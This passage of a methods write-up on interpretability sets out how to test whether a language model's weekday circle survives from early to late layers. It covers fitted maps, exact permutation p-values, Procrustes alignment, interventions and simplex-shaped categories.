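where the numerator is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. The radius relative to the residual stream matters too. A circle of radius 2 makes up a fifth of a stream of length 10 but only a fifteenth of one of length 30, although c is 1.

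### Maps fitted on other words

A map fitted to the seven weekday centroids can match them across layers whatever the model did, so this procedure fits the map on other words. It records activations at both layers for ordinary text without any weekday names, fits a rotation and a ridge-regularised affine map to them, and applies each map to the weekday centroids from the test templates. Oskin similarly fitted a rotation to ordinary tokens, and it predicted how concepts moved. Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of their words and predicted those words' movements from the rest.

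Fitting the map requires many more tokens than the stream has dimensions. Gabriel and colleagues had only 128 texts for fitting maps between spaces of up to 2,048 dimensions. Accuracy stopped rising at 200 dimensions because 128 centred points span at most 127 dimensions, and the extra dimensions contained no variance. They first took this plateau for a property of the models.

The fitting words also need to resemble weekdays somewhat. If ordinary text hardly varies along the directions that separate the days, the ridge penalty shrinks those directions, while a rotation maps them arbitrarily. Gabriel and colleagues saw a similar failure when they fitted a shared space to English prose and tested it on code and foreign languages. Adding code and foreign-language text to the fit raised accuracy on held-out examples of such text from 0.45 to 0.84. For weekdays, the fitting text could include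 words such as "today", "tonight", "Christmas" and "spring", with the months held out as a second test.

The predictions worth comparing are no change, the rotation and the affine map. A poor result for the rotation alone doesn't prove much. In the comparison between models, rotations within the top 100 components beat unrestricted linear maps at the final layer (0.91–0.93 against 0.82–0.85) but did far worse in the middle layers (0.26–0.40 against 0.56–0.67). If a map also fails on other held-out words, its failure on weekdays isn't evidence about weekdays in particular.

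### Shuffling the day labels

A simple test of calendar order adds up the distances between consecutive days, including Sunday to Monday, and compares the total with the totals for other orders. Starting from a different day or reversing the direction doesn't change the total, so only 360 of the 5,040 orders are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/360, or about 0.0028, even if the days form a perfect circle.

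Software can easily report a smaller one. Among 10,000 random shuffles, about 28 will be calendar order with a different starting day or direction. A program that counts only strictly shorter tours ignores those ties and may report a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the correct formula,

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of alternative labellings with distinct scores and b is the number that do at least as well as the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact for random shuffles if each comes from a different group of equivalent labellings. For weekdays it is simpler to try all 360 orders.

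This limit matters when a study tests many layers. Gupta and colleagues found calendar order at all 27 layers from 2 to 28. If each layer counts as a separate test with p = 1/360, the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, gives 27/360 = 0.075, so none of the 27 perfect results is significant. Summing the tour lengths over all layers and testing the total once avoids this. Using months also helps, because twelve labels have almost 20 million distinct circular orders.

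At the other extreme, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) used three labels for posts of different ages. Three labels have only six possible orders, so the probability of getting a given order by chance is at least 1/6. The study therefore also took the most frequent order from one period and looked for it in another, where it occurred in only 2 of 27 observations. An order found with one set of weekday templates can be checked in the same way on a second set.

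Each shuffle should reassign the labels of whole days, so that all the Monday activations are labelled, say, Thursday. Shuffling the labels of the 140 activations individually would only test whether the model represents the day at all. Every fitting step that uses the order of the labels, such as fitting a circular probe, has to run again for each shuffle. The principal components of the centroids can stay the same because they don't depend on which centroid is called Monday.

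*The Granularity Axis* (2026) looked for a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction stayed fixed while the labels were shuffled, but weaker when the direction was recomputed from the shuffled labels.

#### An agreement score of 0.914

A high score can be much less convincing once it is compared with a baseline. Gabriel and colleagues tested whether five language models agree on which categories of text are similar. They computed the distances between ten category centroids in each model, and the rank correlation of these distances between models averaged 0.914.

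Two categories, code and non-English text, were far from everything else in every model. Without them the correlation fell to 0.808. When the researchers shuffled the category labels, the correlation still averaged 0.627, with a standard deviation of 0.117, and the real value exceeded only 95.2% of the shuffled ones (p ≈ 0.048). They suggest that even random groups of texts correlate across models because the models are all sensitive to simple properties such as word length and rarity.

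The researchers dropped this result and compared individual texts instead. The correlation was lower, at about 0.65, but it was far stronger evidence because shuffled scores now centred on zero with a standard deviation of at most 0.04. Similar precautions for the days of the week would be to report the shuffled average next to every score and to repeat the comparison with each day left out in turn. Saturday and Sunday are the most likely to dominate the comparison.

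### From cheap tests to costly ones

1. **Same plane.** Measure the principal angles between the two planes and compare them with the noise ceiling. Then try the layer-5 probe at layer 20. A probe that works is good evidence that the direction is still there, whereas a failed probe may only be a fragile one.

2. **Procrustes alignment.** Fit a rotation to the weekday centroids and measure how much of the mismatch it removes. With both tables scaled to the same norm, this is

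   1 − ‖Y − XR‖ / ‖Y − X‖.

The value is 1 if the circle has moved intact to a perpendicular plane and 0 if its days now run in steps of two. It is also near 0 if the only change is noise that no rotation can remove, so the remaining mismatch needs reporting too.

3. **Affine fit.** Apply the maps fitted on other words. If the affine map predicts the late circle much better than the rotation does, the layers have probably stretched it.

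4. **Dictionary.** If a crosscoder already exists for the model, check how well it reconstructs the weekday centroids at each layer and follow the whole group of weekday latents. Training one just for this question is rarely worthwhile, because the labels are already known.

5. **Intervention.** Swap days at layer 5 and measure the response at layer 20. Replacing each day with the other six takes 840 runs, so most of the cost is in designing controls rather than in computing. Without a ready-made dictionary, a researcher can go straight from the affine fit to this step.

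*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) used a version of the Procrustes measure that also allows rescaling. Raju changed 1% of the amino acids in protein sequences and compared the embeddings before and after. Scores that included pairwise distances made the largest model look more stable than the next largest. Rotation removed about 5% of the largest model's mismatch and almost the same share of the next largest's. Raju interprets the largest model's 5% as a drift of the whole representation that pairwise distances can't detect, but rotation leaves the other 95% unexplained. To count a weekday circle as rotated, rotation would need to remove much more of the mismatch.

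For the intervention, the confidence interval should come from resampling templates, not individual prompts, because the seven versions of one sentence aren't independent. Gupta and colleagues did this in their clock-time experiment, resampling 12 sentence openings 2,000 times.

### From results to verdicts

In the table, "follows" means that the late circle moves to the new day after a swap, and moves much more than after an equally large edit in a random plane.

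| Planes | Shape | Map fitted on other words | Late circle after a swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | matches | predicts little or no change | follows | persists |
| different | matches | rotation predicts the new position | follows | rotates with the rest of the stream |
| different | matches | fails | follows | rotates separately, or the model recomputed it from the early circle |
| tilted, with a larger radius | matches | either | follows | persists, with a second copy added |
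| either | stretched | affine map predicts it, rotation doesn't | follows | carried forward but reshaped |
| either | days in another order | fails | follows | a new structure computed from the old one |
| different | matches | either | stays at the original day | rebuilt |
| same | matches | either | stays at the original day | rebuilt in place, or repaired after the edit |
| either | matches | either | moves part of the way | partly rebuilt, or traces of the original day survived the swap |
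| either | no better than shuffled labels | either | no clear response | undecided |

If a map predicts the late circle well but the swap has no effect, the swap result should settle whether the late circle comes from the early one, since the map may work only because both circles depend on the token.

If a circle in the same plane does not change after the swap, later layers must have cancelled the edit. As with backup components, comparing each block's output in the normal and edited runs shows whether those layers always write the circle or only restore it after an edit.

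If the response is partial, the original day may have survived outside the plane, so the next step is to swap all six dimensions spanned by the weekday centroids. If the response is still partial, some of the circle probably comes from elsewhere.

The third row also needs tests at the layers in between, where the model may hold something like Llama's number code instead of a circle.

### What changes for a simplex

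When categories sit at the corners of a simplex, a matching shape is very weak evidence that the structure has survived from one layer to the next, because a few random points in a space of very many dimensions also form a nearly regular simplex. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005) showed in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* that, under fairly general conditions, nearly all the randomness in such points is in the simplex's orientation.

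The orientation can therefore provide evidence that is missing from the shape. Suppose mammals, birds, fish and reptiles form a regular tetrahedron at layer 5, and we compare each corner with the same category's corner at layer 20, without fitting a rotation. If the tetrahedron hasn't moved, the cosine between the two tables is 1 with the correct labels, 1/3 if two labels are swapped, and 0 or less for every other assignment. The correct labelling gives the highest cosine of the 24 possible, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Six categories would lower it to 1/720.

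If the tetrahedron has moved between layers, a rotation fitted to its own corners will match any labelling. A rotation fitted on unrelated words doesn't use the corners, so the same 24-way test can check whether it takes each corner in the early layer, such as bird, to the corner with the same label in the late layer.

The sampling also changes, because a category has many members while a day has only one name. The design needs perhaps 20 species per category in each of several templates. Some species should be held out of the fit to test whether they land at the right corner in both layers.

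Groups of unrelated words make a useful baseline. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that they form simplexes too, though these may differ in size from those of real categories. A reader commenting on an earlier version of that post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*, repeated the analysis with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random groups formed simplexes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Averaging should produce this difference, because the average of n unrelated vectors shrinks roughly as 1/√n, while anything that all birds share remains. This is only one informal check, but it is a reason to compare the size of the real simplex with that of random groups at each layer.

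A simplex leaves more questions for interventions to answer, and their results are also harder to interpret. Swapping the bird corner for the fish corner in a prompt about a robin leaves "robin" in the activation, and later layers can compute the bird category from the species. The late corner may then barely move, even if it comes directly from the early corner in a normal run. A second swap, which replaces the whole activation with one from a prompt about a salmon, shows how far an intervention at that layer and token can move the late corner. If even that has little effect, the late category probably doesn't depend on this token at layer 5. If only the full replacement moves the late corner, the late category could depend on the early corner, the species or both.
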